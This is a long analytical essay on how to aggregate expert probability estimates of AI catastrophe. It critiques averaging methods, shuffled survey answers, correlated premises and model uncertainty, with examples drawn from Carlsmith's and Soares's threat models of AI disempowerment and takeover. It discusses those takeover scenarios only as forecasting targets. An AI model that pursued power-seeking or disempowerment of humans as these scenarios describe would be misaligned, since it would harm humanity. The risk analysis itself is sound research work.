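A reader who finds answers ranging from 0.5% to 95% should look for the reason they differ before deciding how unsure to be. If the cause is random error, the average is more reliable than almost any single answer, and the reader can be much surer than the spread suggests. If the forecasters know different things, someone who gathered all their evidence might be surer than any of them, so the reader should ask what each has seen. If they have different priors, collecting more answers will only give a better picture of those priors, and the reader will still have to decide how plausible the claim was to begin with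 and how much weight the arguments deserve.

Someone who sees only the forecasts may be unable to follow this advice. Gneiting and Ranjan accept that combining forecasters' information is ideal but usually impossible. They quote earlier statisticians who blamed the amount of data, commercial secrecy and experts' inability to explain their intuitions. Satopää and colleagues show that there is no best way to combine forecasts without assuming something about how much information the forecasters share. A person who can't see anyone's evidence may therefore have nothing better than the spread.

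This reply has some merit. A reader can't reconstruct the evidence behind most of the numbers that respondents gave in the survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*. Wide disagreement should at least warn the reader that some respondents know or assume something that others don't. Averaging the answers to a yes-or-no question is also fairly cautious, since the average tends to be too close to 50% if people are calibrated and partly corrects their overconfidence if they are not. *Updating on the evidence of others* argues that laypeople can sometimes resolve disagreements between experts by multiplying their odds instead. If one person says 0.5% and another says 95%, the average is about 48%. Multiplying their odds gives about 9%, assuming that both started at 50% and have independent evidence. A reader who can't check those assumptions has little reason to prefer 9%.

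But the reply supports only a best available credence. It doesn't show that the individual answers are possible values of a hidden quantity, or that their spread has the right width to represent uncertainty about that quantity. The reader can also avoid some of the ignorance, because a survey can ask people what they have read and what they thought beforehand. Learning the starting views of the two people who both said 80% could move the reader's estimate to 64% or to 99%, depending on what those views were.

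## Whether a premise's probability is a parameter at all

A distribution built from people's answers must be over some quantity. For the crate of bolts, that quantity is the share of faulty bolts, which somebody could count. For disempowerment, it would have to be the probability of disempowerment, so an analyst who carries the spread of answers through the argument needs credences about a probability. Several readers of *'Dissolving' AI Risk* objected that, for an event that either happens or doesn't, such credences reduce to a single credence in the event, and that the essay's headline figure of 1.6% is too low to be that credence.

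### How two layers of probability become one

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 40% chance that a candidate has a good campaign team, which would give her a 70% chance of winning, and a 60% chance that she has a poor one, which would give her a 45% chance. The voter's credence that she will win should be 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 45%, or 55%. This is the *law of total probability*. If the possibilities have probabilities *q*<sub>1</sub>, *q*<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the event A has probability *p*<sub>1</sub> in the first, *p*<sub>2</sub> in the second and so on, then

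*P*(A) = *q*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>1</sub> + *q*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + …

One of the essay's readers made the point with coins. Somebody flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, they flip a second coin that lands heads 99% of the time; if tails, one that lands heads 1% of the time.

| | Second flip is heads | Second flip is tails |
|---|---|---|
| First flip is heads | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| First flip is tails | 0.5% | 49.5% |
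| **Total** | **50%** | **50%** |

A person who has to bet on the second flip without seeing the first should use 50%. The table contains only ordinary probabilities of ordinary events, although we could also describe the game as giving heads "a 50% chance of a 99% chance". *Higher Order Probabilities* shows that totals like those in the bottom row can always replace probabilities of probabilities, even when the lower layer consists of frequencies and the upper layer of degrees of belief.

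In the essay's simulation, 7.6% of the synthetic estimates were above 35%. If each estimate describes a world we might live in, the overall risk is at least 0.076 × 35%, or 2.66%, even if the risk is zero in all the other worlds. That minimum is already more than 1.6%. About 5% of the estimates were at or above 50%, and counting those at 50% instead of 35% raises the minimum to roughly 3.4%, which is above the Future Fund's threshold of 3%.

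A reader asked the essayist how 1.6% could be consistent with the much higher answers most respondents had given. The essayist replied that most respondents were wrong, because their single numbers didn't account for how low draws compound. But that compounding lowers the typical product, not the mean. Someone torn equally between 30% and 90% on a premise should answer 60%. With two independent premises like this, the four equally likely products are 9%, 27%, 27% and 81%. Three of them are below 36%, but the average of all four is 36%, the same as 60% × 60%.

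### Averages for betting and averages for pooling forecasts

A ticket that pays $1 if an event happens is worth 10 cents on average if the event's probability is 10%, and 20 cents if it is 20%. Because the ticket's value is proportional to the probability, a buyer who is unsure of the probability can pay up to the arithmetic mean of the ticket's possible values. The Future Fund had described its probabilities as betting odds it considered fair, so the relevant figure for its contest was the simulation's arithmetic mean, 9.65%.

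The reader who proposed the coins initially thought the essay's figure was a geometric mean of probabilities. That rule would give heads and tails 9.9% each. The geometric mean of odds does better. The odds of heads are 99 with one coin and 1/99 with the other, so their geometric mean is 1, or 50%. But this answer is right only because the example is symmetrical. If heads on the first flip leads to another fair coin instead, the probability of heads on the second flip is (50% + 1%)/2, or 25.5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives about 9.1%. Someone who believed the 9.1% would be willing to sell $1 tickets on heads for 10 cents each. Over 1,000 rounds, they would take in $100 and pay out about $255.

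*Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a case in which the geometric mean of odds produces probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Exactly one of three events, A, B and C, will happen. The first expert gives A 50% and the others 25% each, the second expert favours B in the same way, and the third favours C. The linear pool gives each event one third. The geometric mean of odds gives each 32.5%, which makes 97.5% in total. We could scale all three up to one third, but then the probability of A would depend on whether anybody had also asked about B and C.

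People who defend the geometric mean of odds usually have a different task in mind, which is to combine several people's forecasts into one. They treat a forecast of 0.1% as a report from somebody who may have had a strong reason to go so low, not as a world that might turn out to be ours. A reply to *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes a simulation in which the probability of an event starts at 50% and moves up or down as news arrives. Each expert follows the news up to a random moment, then reports the probability. All the experts are calibrated, but those who stopped later know more, and their forecasts tend to be closer to 0% or 100%. The geometric mean of odds outperforms the linear pool here because it gives extreme forecasts more influence, and its advantage grows as the news becomes more volatile. The reply also reports that it consistently beats the linear pool on yes-or-no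 questions at Metaculus, a forecasting site.

But an extreme forecast doesn't always reflect better information. A person who knows nothing about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 flips a probability of about one in a million. Somebody who gives one sequence 10% is claiming to know something remarkable. The linear pool can also go badly wrong. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth person puts it at one in ten, their average is about one in 100, which could make the tickets seem well worth buying.

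A more theoretical defence is that the geometric mean of odds gives the same result whether forecasters pool before or after learning new evidence, as long as they agree on how strong the evidence is. The linear pool with fixed weights lacks this property. Opponents reply that the evidence should also change each forecaster's weight, as in Carla's case, and that the linear pool then has the property too.

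These arguments concern forecasts that people actually made, but nearly all of the 5,000 synthetic estimates mix several people's answers and may match nobody's view. When the essayist concludes that we probably live in a world with a risk below 3%, he or she treats the estimates as possible worlds, and the law of total probability then requires the arithmetic mean. The 1.6% figure makes sense only if the estimates are forecasts. The essayist acknowledged this difficulty to a reader, saying that the choice of mean might depend on whether the resampled numbers were still like forecasts or had become more like outcomes. The essayist wasn't sure there was a principled reason to prefer either mean, and cared much more about the shape of the distribution.

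The geometric mean of odds also doesn't give a single answer for the forecasts themselves. It gave 23.2% for the survey's direct answers and 18.7% when applied to the separate premises. At a reader's request, the essayist also applied it to the product of each respondent's six answers and got 2.3%, presumably because a few of those products were tiny.

### Why spread matters in the Drake equation

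The Drake equation gives an expected number of civilisations, *N*, not a probability. The chance that the galaxy is empty is roughly e<sup>−*N*</sup>, which is 61% when *N* is 0.5, 0.7% when *N* is 5, and 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup> when *N* is 100.

Suppose *N* is equally likely to be 0 or 200. The galaxy is certain to be empty if *N* is 0, so the chance that it is empty is 50%. Putting the average *N*, 100, into the formula instead gives 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. The same thing happens in the nine-factor example from Sandberg and colleagues, where *N* also averages 100 but the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time. The curve is so steep that low values of *N* raise the chance of an empty galaxy far more than high values reduce it.

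In the six-premise argument, the probability of catastrophe is proportional to each premise's probability. If five premises stay fixed and the sixth becomes twice as likely, catastrophe becomes twice as likely. So when the premises' probabilities are drawn independently, spreading them around their means doesn't change the mean probability of catastrophe.

The Drake calculation also supports the arithmetic mean. Each draw of *N* gives a chance that the galaxy is empty, and the 21.45% is the arithmetic mean of those chances. Their geometric mean would be 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>, because the geometric mean of e<sup>−*N*</sup> over many draws is e raised to minus the average *N*. The geometric mean of the odds is also below 10<sup>−43</sup>. Summarising the toy galaxy the way the essay summarised AI risk would therefore make an empty galaxy seem almost impossible, which would bring back the Fermi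 paradox.

### What an unknown probability could be

A person can be unsure of a premise's probability only if there is a probability that they don't know. Gaifman (2016), in *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities*, presents a mathematical framework in which an event can have a "true" probability. Gaifman allows this to mean the event's objective chance, the probability that an expert assigns to it, or the probability that somebody would eventually assign once they knew more.

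If a premise's probability is an unknown parameter, it can't easily be the person's own present credence. Uchii's *Higher Order Probabilities and Coherence* (2022) extends the usual conditions for consistent credences to credences about credences. Under the extended conditions, a person has a credence of 30% in a claim if and only if they are certain that their credence in it is 30%. Real people fall short of this, as Carlsmith did when his estimate varied between 1% and 10%. But he was uncertain about his own opinion, and he could have resolved that uncertainty without learning anything about AI.

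An objective chance would be a feature of the world, like a radium atom's chance of decaying in the next hour. Coins and bolts fit that description less clearly, but a theorem by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti explains why we can treat them as having unknown chances. Suppose a person thinks the order of results in an endless series of flips doesn't matter, so that heads-tails is as likely as tails-heads. Their credences will then match those of someone who believes the coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads and who has a probability distribution over its possible values. But the theorem applies only to a series of events. Humanity either loses control to AI or it doesn't, and there is no series of similar cases whose frequency could serve as the unknown chance, as the share of faulty bolts does.

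Some people reject objective chances more generally. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, the physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that probabilities express logical inferences about individual cases and need not correspond to physical "propensities". He used the term "mind projection fallacy" for the mistake of treating probabilities as properties of the world.

If the true probability is the one an expert would give, the distribution describes uncertainty about which respondent is the expert. The analyst should then sample a respondent and use all of that person's answers, rather than sample each answer separately. This again gives the linear pool of the respondents' totals.

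The third reading suits AI risk best, since we can all imagine knowing more than we do. But the distribution then depends on how much more we imagine knowing. A person with a 20% credence in catastrophe can imagine knowing everything, including how things turn out. Their credence would then be either 0% or 100%, and they think 0% is four times as likely. They could say that we probably live in a world with no risk, and so could anybody whose credence is below 50%. So the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world has no definite meaning until its author specifies which facts distinguish one world from another.

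The same credence can be split across possible true probabilities in many ways. A 10% credence could be an equal chance of 9.9% and 10.1%, an equal chance of 1% and 19%, or a 10% chance of 99.1% and a 90% chance of 0.1%. The average is 10% each time, as *Miller's principle* requires. Under this principle, a person who learns only that an event's true probability is *p* must have a credence of *p* in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning* gives a version for finitely many possible worlds, in which a proposition's probability is a weighted average of its probabilities in those worlds.

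### Resilience and the value of finding out

In *Probability Theory* (2003), Jaynes considers someone who has examined a penny closely and found it fair. They would give heads 50%, and might also give 50% to the claim that there was once life on Mars. The first credence would hardly change whatever else they learned before the toss, but a single fossil could move the second almost to 100%. The credence in heads is much more *resilient*, meaning that new evidence would move it much less.

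Jaynes represented this difference with propositions he called A<sub>*p*</sub>. Anyone who accepted one of them would give A the probability *p*, whatever other evidence they had. A person can spread their credence over these propositions, and the mean of that distribution is their ordinary credence in A. Its width reflects how far new evidence could move that credence. The essay *The Ap Distribution* describes this as a way to give a probability about a probability. Jaynes introduced the idea while discussing how an ageing robot could store general conclusions without remembering every fact behind them. Used this way, the distribution summarises one reasoner's knowledge and doesn't assume that there is a hidden probability that Mars once had life.

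The essayist's house shows what the extra layer can add. Its overall risk of fire is 10% a year, but the true risk is 50% if Smith did the wiring and 1% if he didn't, which implies about an 18% chance that Smith did it. The table compares this house with one whose risk is known to be 10% every year, assuming the owner repairs any damage but leaves the wiring alone.

| | Risk known to be 10% | Risk either 50% or 1% |
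|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fire in the first year | 10% | 10% |
| Chance in the second year, after a fire in the first | 10% | 46% |
| Chance in the second year, after no fire in the first | 10% | 6% |
| Chance of five years without a fire | 59% | 78% |
| Average wait for the first fire | 10 years | 82 years |

A fire in the first year raises the probability that Smith did the wiring from 18% to 92%, so the probability of a fire the next year is about 46% (0.92 × 50% + 0.08 × 1%). An insurer can ignore the second layer and charge both owners the same premium for a one-year policy, but not for a five-year policy, because the chance of five years without a fire is not a linear function of the yearly risk.

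The second layer also determines how much more information is worth. Suppose a fire would cost the owner $100,000, rewiring costs $20,000 and reduces the risk to 1%, and only the coming year matters. Without more information, the owner should leave the wiring alone, because the expected cost is $10,000 without rewiring and $21,000 with it. If the owner could find out who did the wiring, they would rewire only if it was Smith, and their expected cost would fall to about $4,700. The information is therefore worth about $5,300. If the risk were known to be 10%, learning the electrician's name would be worth nothing.

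The essayist was right that a distribution can contain useful information that its mean leaves out, but how to use it depends on what separates the high-risk cases from the low-risk ones. In a hypothetical example from one of the essay's readers, a quarter of experts think it almost impossible that alignment will be much harder than building attractive but misaligned systems, and three quarters think it almost certain. If they disagree about a fixed technical fact, work on alignment might achieve little, since the problem would be either easy anyway or nearly hopeless. But if alignment is easy for well-funded developers and nearly impossible for everybody else, and the experts disagree about who will be able to build AGI, limiting who can build it could greatly reduce the risk. The experts' answers are the same in both cases but support opposite conclusions about whether the risk is worth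 working on.

### Two people who both answer 50%

Another reader of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* imagined two survey respondents who both put the chance of surviving AI at 50%. The first is certain that survival depends on a coin toss in 2040. The second thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Because the second respondent has a wide distribution over how hard the problem is, research could change their estimate a lot, whereas only the toss itself would change the first respondent's.

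The simulation can't distinguish a respondent who is settled on 50% from one who answers 50% because they are torn between 1% and 99%, and the difference could be very large. Suppose all 42 respondents had answered 50% to all six premises. Every synthetic estimate would have been 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 1.6%. (This matches the essay's headline figure by coincidence.) If the respondents were all settled on 50%, that single spike would represent their views fairly. If they were all torn equally between 1% and 99% on each premise, with no connection between the premises, the mean would still be about 1.6%, but more than 98% of the estimates drawn from their views would be below 1% and the rest would be about 94%.

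The opposite error can also occur. If two people answer 5% and 95%, each may regard their figure as final, but the simulation will draw from a wide distribution that neither of them holds. Most people interested in AI risk probably have a good deal of uncertainty behind each number. To measure that uncertainty, the survey would have had to ask them what they might learn and how much it would change their answers.

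## Links between premises and errors in the model

The survey behind *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* collected six answers from each respondent, but the simulation drew a new respondent for each premise. This preserves the spread of answers on each premise but loses any tendency for people who give a low number on one premise to give low numbers on the others.

One of the essay's readers imagined two forecasters with such a tendency. Farah answers 10% to all six premises, which multiply to one in a million. Georg answers 99% to all six, which multiply to 94%. Someone who trusts them equally and keeps each person's answers together would average the two products and get 47%. Drawing the answer to each premise separately gives 64 equally likely combinations, and 57 of them are below 1%, because two answers from Farah are enough to bring the product that low.

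| | Answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to each premise | Half 10%, half 99% | Half 10%, half 99% |
| Share of totals below 1% | 50% | 89% |
| Share of totals around 10% | 0% | 9% |
| Share of totals around 94% | 50% | 2% |
| Mean total | 47% | 2.6% |

The shuffled mean is too low because the later premises' probabilities are conditional on the earlier ones. A person who trusts Farah and Georg equally gives the first premise 54.5%, the average of 10% and 99%. If it turns out to be true, Bayes' rule raises the weight on Georg from 50% to 91%, just as Dina became more credible to Carla when alignment proved difficult. The second premise, given the first, also gets 91%, and the third, given the first two, gets 98%. Multiplying all six figures gives 47%. The simulation in effect uses 54.5% for every premise, without giving Georg more weight when earlier premises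 turn out to be true.

For two premises, the effect of shuffling is easy to write down:

mean of the products = product of the means + covariance

If people who answer high on one premise tend to answer high on the other, the covariance is positive and shuffling lowers the mean. If the covariance is negative, shuffling raises the mean. For example, Wallace answered 10% on possibility and 95% on power-seeking, which multiply to 9.5%, and the software engineer answered 90% and 10%, which multiply to 9%. Shuffling their answers adds combinations that multiply to 1% and 86%, which raises the mean to 26%.

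### The survey with each person's answers kept together

Another reader suggested a way to test whether people's answers to different premises were related. If they weren't, multiplying each respondent's six answers together should give about the same distribution as the synthetic estimates. The essayist calculated both sets of averages.

| | Each person's answers kept together | Answers shuffled |
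|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 17.3% | about 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.3% | 1.6% |

Some respondents had skipped questions, so the columns would not have matched exactly even without shuffling. The essayist concluded that shuffling might roughly halve the result. Given that the inputs were uncertain by orders of magnitude, the essayist thought this error was not clearly negligible but did not clearly invalidate the result. But the arithmetic mean is the relevant average for a bet, and at 17.3% it is slightly above the Future Fund's own 15% and more than ten times the essay's headline figure.

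The geometric mean of odds changed less, but it is a poor test for links between premises. The plain geometric mean of a set of products depends only on the average logarithm of each factor, which shuffling does not change. For Farah and Georg, this mean is about 0.1% whether or not we keep each person's answers together. Odds and probabilities are almost equal when both are small, so the geometric mean of odds behaves similarly unless some of the products are high.

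The essayist called correlation between premises the strongest argument against the method, but expected the conclusions to hold despite it. The survey answers showed more correlations between premises than chance would produce, mostly involving the premise about whether alignment is hard. The essayist knew of no strong theoretical reason for any particular premises to be correlated. The shortened model, with four premises instead of six, also gave nearly the same geometric mean of odds as the full model.

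The shortened model doesn't test this very well. It merged deployment with exposure to dangerous inputs, and disempowerment with catastrophe. The simulation still drew the alignment premise separately, although most of the correlation involved that premise. The comparison also used the average that is least sensitive to correlation.

The correlation table could miss weak links between premises that have a large combined effect. With 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to be statistically significant by the usual test. Six premises form 15 pairs. As a rough illustration, if the link in each pair raised the mean of the product by 4%, and these effects multiplied, the 15 together would raise it by 80%, which is roughly the increase from 9.6% to 17.3%.

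The 19 answers below 10% also came from only ten people. Five gave one each, two gave two, two gave three and one gave four. If the low answers had fallen at random across the survey, about 16 people would have given at least one, and the chance of anyone giving three or more would have been only about one in four. The essayist saw some evidence of general optimism in these counts, but not enough to change the conclusion that low-risk worlds are more likely than high-risk ones.

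### Whether to remove the correlation

The reader who suggested the test also asked whether an analyst should want to keep the correlation. It might reflect real links between the premises. If AI turns out to be more revolutionary than most people expect, there will be stronger incentives to deploy it, more temptation to connect it to important systems, and less chance of stopping it. A forecaster who expects this has a good reason to assign high probabilities to several premises. Alternatively, the correlation might come from errors in reasoning. Someone who finds disasters hard to imagine might lower every probability a little.

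The analyst should keep each person's answers together if the correlation reflects different views of the world. If it reflects only temperament, the analyst may want to remove it, but shuffling is an odd way to do that. Suppose Farah is too cheerful, Georg is too gloomy, and a sensible forecaster would be halfway between them on every premise. Averaging their answers corrects both errors, and six premises at 54.5% multiply to 2.6%. This matches the shuffled mean, but a single figure does not support a distribution in which 89% of the totals are below 1%. Those totals arise only if Farah might be right to be cheerful about some premises while Georg is right to be gloomy about the rest.

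The essayist preferred to summarize the two forecasters with 0.4%, the geometric mean of odds of their totals, because the average, 47%, barely reflects how small Farah's total is. The essayist added that either number could mislead and that it was better to look at the whole distribution. But shuffling changes that distribution from an even split between two extremes to a large majority of low totals.

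An analyst can't tell from the numbers alone which explanation is right. A survey could ask people for their reasons, and if someone's low answers all rested on one belief, such as that AI progress will be slow, the analyst could examine that belief directly.

### One list of premises for everybody

Even when an analyst keeps each person's answers together, all the respondents have answered questions about the same six premises. If that list leaves out a route to catastrophe, every respondent's estimate shares the error, and the spread of the estimates won't show it. The model could be wrong even if the respondents agreed perfectly on every premise.

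Carlsmith's argument is *conjunctive*, meaning that its conclusion requires every premise to hold, whereas a *disjunctive* argument needs only one of several possibilities. Several readers objected that a long conjunctive argument tends to produce a low probability whatever the subject. One of them multiplied six random numbers between 10% and 90%, and repeated this thousands of times with new numbers. Such products average about 1.6%.

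Another reader suspected that many respondents had stayed near 50% because anything else felt overconfident, or had not fully assumed that the earlier premises were true. Six answers of 50% give a 1.6% probability of catastrophe if all six events are needed for catastrophe, but 98.4% if all six are needed for humanity to survive. The reader thought a survey of the second kind would overestimate the risk as badly as the first underestimated it.

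The essayist replied that a good model multiplies probabilities where several things must happen together and adds them where there are alternatives, so people who saw more alternative routes to the outcome should publish a model with numbers. The essayist's search had found only Carlsmith's list, with numbers from Carlsmith and ten reviewers. That is a fair reason to use the list, but weak evidence that it is right. Overlapping routes are harder to put numbers on than a chain of steps, so people who believe in many routes may be less likely to publish a model.

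Nate Soares, the reviewer who combined several of Carlsmith's premises, has made an argument close to the reverse of Carlsmith's. He puts the probability of ruin from AGI within our lifetimes above 90%, because he thinks many separate things have to go right to avoid it. A leading organisation needs a way to use AGI that protects the world, and enough time to align its system first. Its researchers have to notice every lethal problem in advance, and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and the technology must not leak. Soares calls this a toy model and gives no probabilities for the separate requirements.

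He also anticipates the objection that multiplying many chances of success would exaggerate the danger. A civilisation that solves one of these problems is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival can't be lower than the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. If survival had ten independent requirements, each with a 60% chance of being met, the chance of survival would be 0.6%. But if there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent enough to meet all such requirements, the chance of survival is at least 10%, however many there are. Correlation raises the chance of survival here for the same reason that it raised the risk for Farah and Georg.

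Soares's list also has gaps. One commenter complained that Soares treats a rogue AGI's victory over humanity as nearly certain without listing it as a premise. Carlsmith's list includes this as a separate premise, and his reviewers disagreed widely about it.

There can also be several ways to satisfy a single step. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, a research institute that is very pessimistic about AI, argues that AGI could quickly outperform humans at science through any of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. If there were four such advantages, each independently 30% likely to be enough, the step would have a probability of 76%, but a respondent who thought of only one advantage might answer 30%.

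Adding up the probabilities of separate routes to disaster is also difficult, because the same decisions can affect several routes. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that measures against one kind of disaster may make another more likely. Governments might restrict access to the most capable models to reduce some risks, but this could concentrate power, which is another risk. An analyst therefore can't estimate each route separately and combine the results as if they were independent.

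### Letting events happen in either order

Some respondents answered the same questions with different models in mind. The essayist had forgotten to say whether they should allow for some other catastrophe happening before AGI could cause one. Some did, while others assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first, which probably made the average answers slightly too high.

In a second essay, written for an Open Philanthropy contest, the essayist built a model that takes the order of events into account. In Carlsmith's argument, whether AI causes a catastrophe depends only on whether a series of conditions are all met. The second essay adds events that could happen first. Researchers might solve alignment, or something else, such as a nuclear war, might destroy civilisation. AI causes the catastrophe only if it does so before any of these events occurs.

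The essayist simulated this race thousands of times, using dates drawn from the survey and keeping the probability of each step fixed at its average, so that any change in the result would come from the structure of the model. The risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%.

The typical respondent expected catastrophe, if it came, between 2054 and 2057, and a solution to alignment in 2060. In a model that uses only those dates, the solution always arrives slightly too late. But about 20% of respondents put the solution first, and the simulation includes cases like theirs. Moving the arrival of AGI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to find a solution.

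Part of the reduction is probability that moved to other disasters, so not all of it is good news. The model also assumes that alignment is a single discovery that reduces the risk to zero, which the essayist admitted was probably unrealistic. And because it draws dates at random from the survey, it may pair one person's early date for a solution with another person's late date for a catastrophe, which would repeat the problem caused by shuffling answers.

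The essayist didn't claim that this model was better than Carlsmith's for every purpose. A simpler model can be safer when nobody knows whether time, money or expertise is limiting progress on alignment. But the exercise shows that changing the model's structure can change the estimate by a third, even when the probabilities for the steps stay the same. Here the estimate fell, but a model like Soares's would raise it, so there is no general rule for correcting a chain of premises.

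### The chance that the argument is flawed

Ten years before their paper on the Drake equation, Ord and Sandberg had worked on a way to allow for errors in a risk estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an argument can only give the probability of a catastrophe on the supposition that the argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, then

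*P*(X) = *P*(X given A) × *P*(A) + *P*(X given not A) × *P*(not A)

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. The chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is then one in a million, so the reader's overall probability is about a thousand times the report's figure.

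A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals. Many flawed papers would still not be retracted.

They also discuss a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. The analysis estimated the chance of creating a dangerous form of matter at below two in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Two researchers found a gap after the accelerator had been running for five years. The analysis had used the survival of the Earth and other bodies as evidence of safety, but had not allowed for the fact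 that nobody would be here to observe the Earth if it had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, so a flaw in a safety argument doesn't always mean that the danger is greater.

*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same point to courts. It mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10<sup>−40</sup> that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that small, almost all the risk comes from the chance that the estimate is wrong.

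In a synthetic estimate, the second term sets a minimum for the total. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the six-premise argument is badly wrong and, in that case, a 10% chance of catastrophe. The second term is then 0.5%, which is the lowest total anyone who accepts those two figures can have. Farah's total rises from one in a million to 0.5%, while Georg's falls from 94% to 90%. The arithmetic mean of their totals falls only from 47% to 45%, but the geometric mean of odds rises from 0.4% to 17%. Even modest doubt about the model therefore removes most of the extremely low totals that strongly affect the geometric mean of odds.

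Ord and colleagues say that the correction hardly matters when an argument gives a moderate probability. That is true if the chance of a flaw is about one in a thousand, as it might be for good arguments in physics. A list of premises about future AI could easily be much more likely to omit something. If there is a 30% chance that Carlsmith's 5.1% rests on a bad list, the total remains about 5% if the risk in that case is also 5%, but rises to about 19% if it is 50%. We can't determine from the survey's six answers which of those figures to use. Kokotajlo's review is more informative, because he gave an overall probability well above the product of his premises.

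They also find the usual division between parameter and model uncertainty too coarse. An argument can fail because of an error in its background theory, its model or its calculations. For AI risk, the assumption that advanced systems will make plans and pursue goals at all might be an error in the theory. The choice of six premises is part of the model. Using the wrong average, or shuffling answers that belong together, is an error in the calculations, which a survey of opinions about AI would not reveal.

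### A fair spread over models

One reader of the essay suggested collecting several models of AI risk, asking people how much weight each deserves, running the analysis for each model, and averaging the results with those weights. The reader had reservations but thought this would at least reduce the bias from relying on one kind of model.

The result would depend heavily on the weights. Suppose one model is the six-premise chain, with a mean of 17%, and the other is a list of things that must go right, which gives a 90% risk. Giving the second model 10% of the weight produces a risk of about 25%, and giving it half produces about 54%. Counting published models would be a bad way to set the weights. Every model the essayist found used Carlsmith's list, but this was because ten people had reviewed his report, not because eleven people had independently chosen the same structure.

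A fairer approach would have people write their own lists before seeing anyone else's. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues did something similar in *Conditional Trees*. They interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, people unusually skilled at forecasting on general subjects, and helped them build simplified networks of questions about AI risk. The interviews produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views. The researchers wanted to find informative questions, not to measure disagreement about models, but their method lets people disagree about which steps matter as well as how likely each step is.

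To give a fair spread, the models would also have to estimate the same outcome over the same period. Carlsmith's question and the Future Fund's differed in both outcome and period. Each person's probabilities should be kept with that person's model, because an answer about containment may make sense only alongside the earlier answers. Agreement among several models would be reassuring only if their assumptions differed. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that a second safety argument reduces the chance of error to the extent that it doesn't depend on the first.

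Some probability should also go to possibilities that none of the models includes. To judge how much, it is better to check how often experts have left out something important in fields where the outcomes are now known than to run a larger survey, since nobody can give a probability for a step they haven't thought of.

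## How disagreement has compared with error where outcomes are known

Since 1968, a quarterly American survey has asked professional economic forecasters for their best guesses about output and prices, and for the probability that the result will fall in each of several ranges. Using official figures published later, researchers can compare how much the best guesses differed, how uncertain each forecaster claimed to be, and how wrong the guesses were.

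### Two kinds of width

Zarnowitz and Lambros (1983), in *Consensus and Uncertainty in Economic Prediction*, distinguished two ideas that economists had often conflated. *Consensus* is the degree to which different people's best guesses agree, and *uncertainty* is the width of the distribution each person has in mind.

Zarnowitz and Lambros used answers from 80 people who took part in at least 12 of the 51 surveys between late 1968 and mid-1981. One respondent might give a 10% chance that gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country's residents produce, would grow by 8% to 9%, a 40% chance of 9% to 10%, a 35% chance of 10% to 11% and a 15% chance of 11% to 12%. If the probability is spread evenly within each interval, this person's distribution has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points. Zarnowitz and Lambros averaged these standard deviations over the respondents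 and compared the result with the standard deviation of the respondents' best guesses.

| Time left in the year being forecast | GNP growth: spread of best guesses | GNP growth: average person's own uncertainty | Inflation: spread of best guesses | Inflation: average person's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 quarters | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| 2.5 quarters | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
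| 3.5 quarters | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 4.5 quarters | 1.11 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The spread was narrower than the average forecaster's own uncertainty in seven of the eight comparisons, and less than half as wide in the two closest to the end of the year. It also followed changes in that uncertainty only loosely, with correlations over the years ranging from −0.29 to 0.76. Four of the eight correlations were positive and statistically significant at the 10% level, and the other four could have been due to chance. Each correlation was based on only 10 to 13 years of data.

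Zarnowitz and Lambros suggest that best guesses cluster because forecasters use the same data and models and hear one another's predictions. Many may also prefer making the same error as others to making an unusual one. If so, their forecasts may be closest together when they know the least. The average inflation forecast was too low in 38 of 46 cases, so the forecasters' errors were not independent, and averaging dozens of forecasts had not removed the error they shared.

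### What disagreement leaves out

Kajal Lahiri and Xuguang Sheng, two of the economists who defended the randomly drawn forecaster, had earlier worked out what the spread leaves out. In *Measuring Forecast Uncertainty by Disagreement* (2010), they split each forecaster's error into two parts:

error of forecaster *i* = λ + ε<sub>*i*</sub>

Here λ is the shared error, and ε<sub>*i*</sub> is forecaster *i*'s own error. Both average zero, and each forecaster's own error is unrelated to the shared error and to the other forecasters' own errors.

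The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so forecaster *i*'s uncertainty, measured as the variance of the error, is the variance of λ plus the variance of ε<sub>*i*</sub>. Averaging over all the forecasters gives

average uncertainty = variance of shared shocks + average variance of individual errors

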